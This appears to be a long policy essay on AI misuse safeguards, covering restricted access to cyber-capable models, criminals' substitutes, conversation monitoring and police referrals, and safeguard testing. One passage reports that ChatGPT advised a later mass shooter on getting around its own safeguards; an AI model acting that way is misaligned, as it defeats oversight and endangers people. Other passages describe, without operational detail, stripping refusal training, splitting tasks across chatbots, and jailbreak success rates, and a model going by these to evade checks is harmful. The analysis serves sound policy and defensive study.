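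Anthropic said at the launch that a weaker answer is usually more useful than a refusal, but that the filters redirected most questions about biology and chemistry. The company also began keeping all conversations with models of this class for 30 days, even those of business customers, so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, after learning of a way around Fable's filters. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The suspension frustrated customers across the technology and security industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend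 access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that the same standard would halt nearly every release in the industry.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. To obey such an order without shutting down its service, a company would have to check the nationality of all its users beforehand, including the great majority who will never ask about hacking.

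In August OpenAI divided its security programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, without its separate cyber filters, and that Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that the general model completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the filters changed almost nothing for these requests because the general model was still trained to refuse them. Blue is meant for more routine work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

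Companies can also share the results of a dangerous capability without sharing the model. Since August, Anthropic has let business customers of Claude Security use Mythos to scan their own code and suggest repairs, but not for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with security vendors, which build its model into products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A list of flaws is still valuable to an attacker, so the vendor has to make sure customers scan only code they are responsible for.

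Anthropic replaced its single level of approval with three in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with a photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access allows organisations to develop attack tools and carry out authorised break-ins. They must show evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports, and can approve up to 75 users.
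- Specialized Access is for up to 25 people in an organisation that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. The programme is open only to paying customers, and most of them must let Anthropic keep their data.

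### How much more dangerous Mythos was

The case for this rationing depends on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of models that anyone could use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated finding vulnerabilities separately from developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them, though an attacker needs both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. In April, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that month, was two or three months ahead of the trend.

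The evidence on discovery was less clear. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But those organisations had also started to spend far more on looking for flaws, helped by free usage from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same ones. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

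British government testers reached a similar view. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Mythos Preview as a clear step up, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. However, the journalist Quinn pointed out that these tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

A seven-month advantage justifies a delay but not a permanent restriction. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The six-month mark has just passed.

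Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company's publicly available Opus 5.5 model, with its safeguards removed, scored 67.6% on a test of simulated attacks, against 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Restricting only the Mythos models therefore gives little protection, and for models the public can use, the protection comes from the filters.

### Who has to wait

Defenders with early access can repair their software before attackers learn of its flaws, and everyone who installs the repair benefits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's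 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The main objection is that a private company decides who is protected first. Anthropic chose partners whose failure could hurt the most people, which is a reasonable rule if access has to be limited. But it also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, about a thousand times as many as it had let into the programme. A small hospital in a poor country gets the fixes that Microsoft and Google make, but perhaps nobody in the programme is checking its locally written patient database.

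OpenAI still has discretion over who gets access, despite promising "clear, objective criteria", because it also judges how much an applicant could strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That probably favours well-known firms. Daybreak Blue did close one gap. A consultant told Infosecurity Magazine that staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been unable to use leading models while responding to a security incident.

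Anthropic's October rules treat independent researchers less favourably than companies, limiting them to the lowest tier however skilled they are. A small testing firm without formal accreditation must have been in business for a year and employ at least two certified testers. These conditions are easy to check and hard to fake, but they are a better test of a firm's paperwork than of its honesty. Access for foreigners remains uncertain. When the June order ended, US organisations regained access to Mythos first, and Anthropic still consults the US government about the highest tier.

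Early access can also give participants knowledge that others lack. Glasswing's terms restricted how far members could share what they had learned, and one critic argued that no contract should stop anyone from "warning others" about urgent risks, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Anthropic then loosened the terms. Without that change, companies outside the programme might have been the last to hear about flaws in software they used.

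### What a refused criminal does next

Some people whom a chatbot refuses will give up, and others will continue without AI or use a different model. Criminologists call the second outcome displacement. The share of the chatbot's help that a block takes away from criminals is roughly

1 − (d × q),

where d is the share of them who switch to a substitute and q is how good the substitute is compared with the original. If 70% of blocked fraudsters switch to a tool that is 80% as good, the block removes 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44% of the help. If every would-be bomb maker switches, but to a tool that is only 10% as good, the block removes 90%. Blocking is therefore most worthwhile where the model is far better than its substitutes.

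Nobody knows the real values, because none of the access programmes reports what rejected applicants or banned users did next, and a company can't follow people to a rival's service. Researchers would have to track the same offenders across several providers, which would need cooperation among competitors and raise serious privacy problems. The only evidence comes from scattered cases, such as the user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it.

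There is better evidence that substitutes exist, at least for simpler work. After the US government's order in June, Anthropic gave other models the tasks that had caused the alarm. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese open-weight family, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration involved. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was harmless. The tasks were also easy, so the result doesn't show that Kimi can replace Mythos in a difficult attack.

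Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. These substitutes are probably good for routine tasks and noticeably worse for the hardest ones.

Open-weight models are the most lasting alternative, because no company can cut off a user who runs the model on his own computer. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. If the same gap applies to hacking, criminals will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview by the spring of 2027. People with modest skills and equipment can remove such a model's refusal training, and others can then download the altered version. Running a very large model still takes costly hardware, which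 is a bigger obstacle for a lone offender than for an organised group.

Criminals can also pay someone else to provide a chatbot. A service called WormGPT appeared on criminal forums in 2023 and offered a chatbot, built on an open-weight model, that didn't refuse requests. Later sellers reused the name for services that passed requests to commercial models with altered instructions. Such sellers often exaggerate, and they can easily cheat their customers, who can't complain to the police. If a service secretly relies on a commercial model, that model's developer can still detect it and cut it off.

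A careful offender might instead split a task into harmless-looking pieces and give them to several companies' chatbots, so that each company sees only an ordinary question about programming or chemistry. Keeping conversations for 30 days helps a developer link requests made to its own chatbot, but not those made to its rivals'. Companies could share details of suspicious accounts, but doing so routinely would expose many innocent users, so they have good reason to limit it to serious cases. Splitting a task also requires knowing which pieces it needs and how to put them together, which is already much of the expertise that safeguards are meant to withhold.

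### What developers of open-weight models can still do

The developer of an open-weight model has to make its most important safety decisions before the release. It can remove the model's refusals and test that version, on the assumption that criminals will have the same thing. If that version gives dangerous help, the developer can offer the model only as a hosted service or delay the download until defenders have had time to prepare. It can also publish a smaller model that lacks the dangerous ability.

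Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. A model that never learned how to handle a dangerous virus can't explain it even after someone removes its refusals, although a user could supply the missing documents or train the model further. This works less well for hacking, because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general skill in programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Developers can try to make safety training harder to undo, but this mostly increases the effort a determined user needs.

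Such measures also disadvantage lawful users. Researchers choose open-weight models partly because they can study and alter them freely, and many organisations want to keep confidential data on their own computers. Delaying release by a few months would preserve most of these benefits while giving others time to repair software. But a delay works only if rival developers also wait, and companies that compete by publishing first have little reason to.

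### Defences that do not depend on the chatbot

Fixing a system's flaws makes it harder to attack, whichever model the attacker uses. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they can't easily handle hundreds of new reports. Anthropic's August fund offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help them. OpenAI said in April that its Codex Security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities. Users must also install the fixes, and Epoch AI expects they will have to do so much faster if abilities like those of Mythos become widely available.

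Companies can also limit what an intruder can reach after getting in, for example by separating their networks and giving each employee only the access they need. Most of this work falls to the companies that make and run software, whatever the chatbot developers do. In August 2026, more than a hundred companies signed an open letter on AI-related cyber threats.

Banks can interrupt fraud when the victim tries to send money. A bank can notice that a pensioner is about to send her savings to a new account abroad, even if it doesn't know who wrote her a loving message. It can check whether the recipient's name matches the account, delay the transfer and call her. Fraudsters coach their victims to lie to the bank. Delays also annoy customers making honest payments, so banks face the same problem of false positives as chatbot developers. But banks have evidence that a chatbot lacks, including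 the amount, the destination and the customer's past behaviour.

Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent biological attacks by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. This helps even when an attacker has excellent instructions from an open-weight model, because they still need the material. Screening may miss a sequence that doesn't resemble any known threat, which is a growing concern as AI gets better at designing biological molecules. It also works only if nearly all suppliers take part, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check.

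## Monitoring conversations and reporting threats to the police

A chatbot's developer may be able to read a user's plan for a crime weeks before anyone acts on it, whereas a bank or DNA supplier might notice a suspicious payment or order. People who commit mass shootings often reveal their intentions beforehand, which specialists in preventing such attacks call "leakage". Mother Jones (2026) interviewed five of these specialists and reported that dangerous cases involving chatbots were becoming more common. A classmate or a stranger can report leakage on social media, but usually only the developer can report it when it appears in a private chat. The developer therefore has to decide how closely to monitor its users and when to report them to the police.

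### From a flag to a police report

Suppose a man who has lost his job complains to ChatGPT about his former manager every night for a month, then asks what time her office closes. According to OpenAI's April 2026 post, the company's software searches for signs of danger using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and comparisons with known files. It analyses users' behaviour as well as their words, so the harmless question about closing time may attract attention because of the month of complaints.

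If the software flags the man's messages, a trained reviewer reads them and the surrounding conversation, and considers any pattern in his earlier use. The reviewer decides whether he broke OpenAI's rules and, separately, whether he may hurt someone. A user who types threats to see how the chatbot reacts breaks the rules but may not be dangerous, while the man in this example may not have broken any rule yet. When a user breaks the rules on violence, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts, and it tries to stop the user from opening new ones.

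If the reviewer thinks the man may really attack his manager, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk by "structured criteria". With such criteria, reviewers ask the same questions about every case, so the result depends less on who reviews it. The post doesn't list the questions, but it mentions the target, means and timing of the planned violence. The man has named a target and hinted at a time, but he hasn't mentioned a weapon. OpenAI's criteria are flexible enough to allow a referral anyway, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases.

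Under its April wording, OpenAI notifies the police when the risk to others is "imminent and credible". If a man says he will kill his manager when he leaves hospital in the spring, the threat may be entirely credible, but it is not imminent. The April wording is firmer than that of August 2025, when OpenAI wrote only that it "may" refer users who pose an imminent threat.

OpenAI can also take milder steps. It may alert parents who have linked their account to their child's if the child seems to be in acute distress, and in April it planned to let adults name a trusted contact. In October it announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously after warning signs in recent chats and would be able to end conversations with users who fixate on violence, Bot Mutiny reported. Ending a chat is easy and does no lasting harm to a user who was wrongly flagged, but the company loses its best chance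 of learning whether a user is dangerous.

A case from Florida shows how a chatbot conversation can reach the police. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst began telling ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship and soon described how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家, which cited USA Today. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, and a deputy who read them saw signs of rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The man had mentioned a place, a gun and a deadline, according to the Chinese news report *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (虎嗅网, 2026).

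Officers checked that the woman was safe, and she showed them screenshots of threatening messages the man had sent her. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges and received eight years' probation. The case was unusually clear because his messages contained nearly everything a reviewer looks for and the victim had her own evidence. The file that reached the sheriff left out ChatGPT's replies, so the deputy could not tell whether the chatbot had calmed the man or encouraged him.

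### What Anthropic and Google promise

Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company disclose personal data when it decides this is necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Google's general policy on emergencies lets it inform a government agency if it reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Google gives suicide prevention as an example, whereas OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police. Anthropic's and Google's policies allow them to report users but do not require it, and are less specific than OpenAI's account of its process.

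Anthropic does make such reports. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), it told the authorities about a conversation in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office, and deputies arrested her at home. She now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). She may be prosecuted mainly for what she typed to a chatbot, whereas the analyst had also threatened his victim directly.

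American law generally lets companies decide whether to report threats. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may reveal about their users' messages. It allows disclosure in an emergency but doesn't require it, as 虎嗅网 pointed out. The Act may not cover chatbots. In December 2026, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

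### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, knew about the future attacker long before OpenAI did. Mother Jones reported that she had a history of suicidal thoughts and had spent time in hospital against her will. In 2023 officers went to her home after she started a fire while on drugs. The police once took guns from the house and later returned them, although the authorities said these were not the guns she used in the attack.

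In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged her ChatGPT account. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to Mother Jones, which drew on earlier reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Employees discussed whether to call the police, and some wanted to. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold for a referral, and OpenAI banned the account. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

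The attacker then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. Mother Jones published the first detailed description of the account's contents in September 2026, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarised it. The magazine reported that ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to avoid its safeguards. It sometimes refused her requests, but she got around the refusals. She also discussed firearms, explosives and mass killing, and she was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack. OpenAI declined to answer the magazine's questions, including whether its software ever flagged the second account.

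On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Two days later, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and gave them information about her use of ChatGPT.

Solomon and other ministers met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She wrote that reviewers could now refer a user to the police even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated flags should be.

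O'Leary did not say exactly when the criteria changed. She wrote that the company had begun working on them with outside experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Global News asked OpenAI for the date and got no answer. If the looser criteria already applied, OpenAI could have used them to recheck the accounts it had banned earlier. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon demanded a similar review in March, telling the company to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

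Victims' families, survivors and the provincial government have sued OpenAI for negligence. The families allege that OpenAI flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI, however, says it found no credible and imminent planning. No court has decided who is right. On 3 December the federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the chat logs, which will let outsiders compare them with both accounts.

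British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating OpenAI. The commissioner's office asked the company in February for its policies and for details of the attacker's conversations. When OpenAI didn't comply, the office opened an investigation in June and ordered it in September to hand over the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The inquiry is mainly about whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its answers, including "the potential for responses to influence behaviour", and not about whether OpenAI should have called the police. It is separate from a joint investigation of OpenAI by four Canadian privacy offices, which published their findings in May.

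It is hard to know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the attacker and had good reason to worry about her, and they might have done nothing more. But a new report about gun violence could have led them to look at her again and ask whether she could get a gun.

### Why most flags are wrong

In hindsight, OpenAI clearly should have reported this user, but reviewers had to recognise her among many people who wrote about violence and never hurt anybody. Future attackers are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. Overlooking this problem is what statisticians call the base rate fallacy.

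The following numbers are invented. A chatbot has 500 million users, and in one year 500 of them, or one in a million, plan serious violence. Its detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else:

- True flags: 90% of 500 = 450
- False flags: 0.1% of 499,999,500 ≈ 500,000

The chance that a flagged user is really planning violence is

450 ÷ (450 + 500,000) ≈ 0.09%,

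or about one in 1,100. A company that sent every flag straight to the police would report more than a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one.

Human reviewers improve these odds a lot. If they keep 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, they refer 405 planners and 5,000 other people, so about one referral in 13 is correct. At ten minutes a flag, the review takes about 83,400 hours, or a year's work for 52 people at 1,600 hours each. A large developer can easily afford that. However, the reviewers would read the private conversations of half a million harmless users, and 95 planners would still go unreported.

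The company could lower the detector's threshold so that it flags weaker signs of danger. Suppose it then catches 95% of the planners but wrongly flags 0.5% of other users. The company could instead keep the original detector and tell its reviewers to refer only the clearest cases. Suppose they then refer half of the true flags and 0.05% of the false ones.

| Policy | Flags to read | Hours of reading | Planners referred | Others referred | Planners missed |
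|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector and reviewers | 500,450 | 83,400 | 405 | 5,000 | 95 |
| Lower threshold for flags | 2.5 million | 416,700 | 428 | 25,000 | 72 |
| Same flags, stricter reviewers | 500,450 | 83,400 | 225 | 250 | 275 |

With the lower threshold, the company finds 23 more planners, but it must read five times as many flags and refers another 20,000 harmless people. The stricter reviewers are right about nearly half of the people they refer, but they miss most of the planners. A company can reduce both kinds of error at once only with a better detector, better reviewers or more information about the user.

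The police often have such information. Suppose that 40% of the planners have a record of violence or weapons offences, but only 2% of the harmless people do. When the police check the 405 planners and 5,000 others, they find records for 162 planners and 100 others. More than 60% of these 262 people are dangerous, so officers can reasonably visit them first. This is a good argument for reporting threats to someone who can see more than a chat log. But the other 243 planners have no record, so the police can't use their files to distinguish them from the 4,900 harmless people who have no record either.

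The example understates the number of false flags because it assumes that the detector judges each user only once a year. OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones. A detector that judged every query separately and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce 2.5 million false flags a day. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 52,000 people working eight-hour days. Companies therefore need far lower error rates for single messages, and they have good reason to look for patterns across conversations.

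"False" is also a rough label, because some of the 5,000 may be suicidal or thinking about violence without having planned any. A visit from a nurse or a call from a friend might help them.

OpenAI's real figures are too sparse for a similar calculation. It reported more than 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every four million of its more than 800 million users. Such a low rate suggests a strict threshold, but it could also mean that the software misses many dangerous users. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company's regular safety reports are due to begin in early 2027. To show whether the system works, those reports would need to include the number of flags, the share that reviewers dismissed, and what the police found when they followed up.

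### Conversations that reviewers reach too late or never

Human review is sometimes too slow to prevent an attack. The man accused of the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT how to operate his gun about three minutes before he began firing, according to chat logs that a local television station obtained. No reviewer could have read the exchange and alerted the police that quickly. Only the chatbot could have responded in time, by refusing to answer. However, his earlier conversations included suicidal thoughts, questions about what happens to school shooters, and a question about when the student union was busiest. Software that connected those conversations might have flagged him sooner.

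Companies also promise not to read some customers' conversations. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under contracts that largely keep OpenAI from seeing what they write. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but a person in the industry told Mother Jones that they were often "a total blind spot". One specialist had seen about half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence at work. Employers buy these plans partly to protect trade secrets and their own clients' data, so they would probably resist routine monitoring. An AI company could still automatically check conversations for threats and alert a contact at the employer, although that contact might be the manager being threatened.

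A ban may also leave the company knowing less about the user. If the user moves to a rival's chatbot or returns under another name, nobody who has read the earlier conversations is watching. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that OpenAI's ban in June 2025 looked like an attempt to limit "corporate risk". The source was guessing at motives, and a company can hardly keep serving someone who uses its product to imagine shootings. But if a user seems dangerous enough to ban for violence, the company should at least have a reason for not telling anyone else, and record it.

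### The dispute over mandatory reporting

The prosecutors who wrote to OpenAI in December 2026 want a mandatory policy of alerting the police, and bereaved families argue in court that the company should have alerted them in June 2025. Their case rests partly on the reluctance of staff to report threats. A specialist in American law enforcement told Mother Jones that staff worry about a threat, then think about the consequences of a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it". A company that reports an innocent user can expect complaints and bad publicity, while a decision not to report usually stays private unless somebody dies. A clear rule would make not reporting harder to justify, and because it would apply to every company, a dangerous user could not avoid it by changing chatbots.

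Political pressure is strongest in Canada. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Bill C-34 would require companies to disclose any criteria they have for contacting the police, but its guidelines on when to contact them would be advisory.

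Civil liberties advocates think even that goes too far. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions* that companies will have to examine vast numbers of lawful conversations to find the few dangerous ones. He expects users to avoid subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental health. He also expects companies that fear large fines to send doubtful cases to the police, who could then read private messages without the judge's permission they would normally need.

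Neilson overstates what the bill requires. It would not require companies to report anyone or to search for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI monitored its users long before the bill existed. His argument about incentives is sounder. If a law punishes companies for missed threats but not for mistaken reports, they will report too much, and the people they wrongly report will suffer for it.

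A mistaken report to the police can do serious harm. When officers expect an armed and violent person, they may arrive with their guns drawn, and a confused or suicidal person may not do what they say. OpenAI has itself cited the distress that needless police involvement can cause users and their families. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that the police often respond badly to the reports they get. He still thinks the companies should be liable when their products encourage people to do harm.

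Reporting may also deter people in distress from confiding in a chatbot. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot about them because it seems private, and the chatbot may persuade them to see a doctor. If they expect a visit from the police, they may tell nobody. 虎嗅网 compared this with a problem that psychotherapists have faced since the 1970s, when California's Supreme Court ruled in the Tarasoff case that they must take steps to protect people whom their patients threaten. Many US states adopted similar rules. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because some patients avoided treatment or some therapists avoided dangerous patients. Therapy patients differ from chatbot users in many ways, and one statistical study can't settle the matter, but it shows that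 mandatory reporting could lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

Suicidal users make it harder to decide when to call the police. OpenAI's 2025 policy left self-harm out of police referrals, but many mass shooters are suicidal. Reviewers who treat suicidal thoughts only as a private matter may miss a sign of danger to others, while treating every suicidal user as a possible killer will send the police to many people who need a doctor. Referral to a mental health crisis team, which the prosecutors accept as an alternative, would suit many of these cases better, though some places have no such team.

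Police can also ask the company for data in an emergency. OpenAI (2025) agrees to such requests if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data is needed to prevent it. It received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, according to its report on government requests. In the first half of 2026 the number of requests rose to 28. The company can therefore refuse the police when it doubts that an emergency exists. A duty to report would need a similar check, or police could come to rely on companies for information that would otherwise require a court's approval.

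A narrow duty is probably the easiest to defend. Companies would have to report specific and serious threats against an identifiable person or place, while trained reviewers would decide what to do about vaguer cases. The Florida analyst would clearly have met that standard. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account might not have, if OpenAI is right that it contained no credible and imminent planning. A rule broad enough to cover her would also cover many users who write about shootings because they are angry, morbidly curious or working on fiction. Legislators who want to prevent another attack like Tumbler Ridge would therefore have to accept far more mistaken reports or rely on the judgement of the companies' staff.

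### Images of child sexual abuse

US law does require companies to report one kind of crime, child sexual exploitation. When a provider learns of an apparent case on its service, it must tell the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, the center reviews each report and forwards it to the appropriate police agency. The law does not require companies to search for such material, but the large ones generally do.

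Software can recognise known images very reliably. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of images that experts have already identified as abuse. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies also use "perceptual" hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. If such a system made one false match per billion images, it would make an average of half a false match among 500 million harmless uploads, compared with the 500,000 false flags in the example about violence.

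The law on child abuse images is also simpler to apply than the law on threats. An image of abuse is illegal whatever the user intends to do with it, and it shows that somebody has already harmed a child. A sentence about killing may be a threat, a joke or a line from a novel, and the reviewer has to guess which. When a company reports a threat, no clearing house checks its judgement before the police act.

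These differences help explain why OpenAI's reports to the center were roughly 300 times as frequent as its police referrals for violence. In the first half of 2026, it made 126,597 reports to the center, covering 126,226 pieces of content. According to OpenAI's explanation of its figures, several reports may concern one user or one file, and the total includes later additions to earlier reports, so it doesn't equal the number of offenders. Reports may also increase because a company has improved its detection or changed its criteria, not because abuse has become more common.

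Hash matching detects only images that have already been catalogued, and generators can produce new ones in seconds. To detect new images, companies need classifiers, which estimate whether a picture shows abuse but make more mistakes than hash matching. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool, guidance for other developers, support for police investigators, and messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help.

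A mistaken accusation alone can ruin a person's life. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged medical photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account.

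## Testing whether the safeguards work

Developers test their safeguards mainly to find dangerous requests that get through, but also to find false alarms, like Google's report about the father in San Francisco, before they harm anyone. A company that says its filters stop 99% of attacks tells the public very little unless it also describes the test.

### What a test has to settle

Suppose Harbour's maker wants to test whether its safeguards keep people from making poison at home. It must first specify the harm, because filters that work well against poisons may do little against fraud. It must also specify the attacker, because a bored teenager may give up after three refusals, while a chemist with a grudge may keep trying for weeks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. Its example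 covers only novices who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on the attempt. Safeguards that stop these novices may not stop a government laboratory.

Test results can depend heavily on the configuration of the product. OpenAI tested one jailbreak of its GPT-5.6 Sol model in several configurations, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's results by the security company Penligent. With blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. After OpenAI added protection against this particular attack, the figure fell to zero. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say which configuration it describes.

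Testers also need to agree on what counts as a failure. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests without changes. OpenAI explains that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress. If each jailbreak took an hour to find, an attack of 100 exchanges would need 100 hours, compared with one hour for a universal jailbreak. This definition suits hacking better than questions about firearms, where one answer may be all the user needs.

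### Fixed sets of requests

The cheapest test is to send every new model the same list of harmful requests, which shows the developer whether a change has made the model safer or reopened an old weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one such test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of a set of high-risk biology requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3%.

That comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had used attacking programs to write requests that would defeat its earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was almost certain to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise the test, OpenAI took half the requests from an attacking program that it had kept out of the training. The test also left out the filters around the models, so ordinary users of both products have more protection than these figures suggest.

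A good list of test requests includes harmless ones too, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with both kinds. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

On OpenAI's own list of severe biology requests, Astra gave a safe response 99.8% of the time. Part of the difference from SecureBio's 82.9% comes from the scoring, because OpenAI accepts any safe answer, while SecureBio counts only refusals and answers that avoid the substance of the question. Some of it may also come from who wrote the requests.

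### Ten chatbots and a simulated teenager

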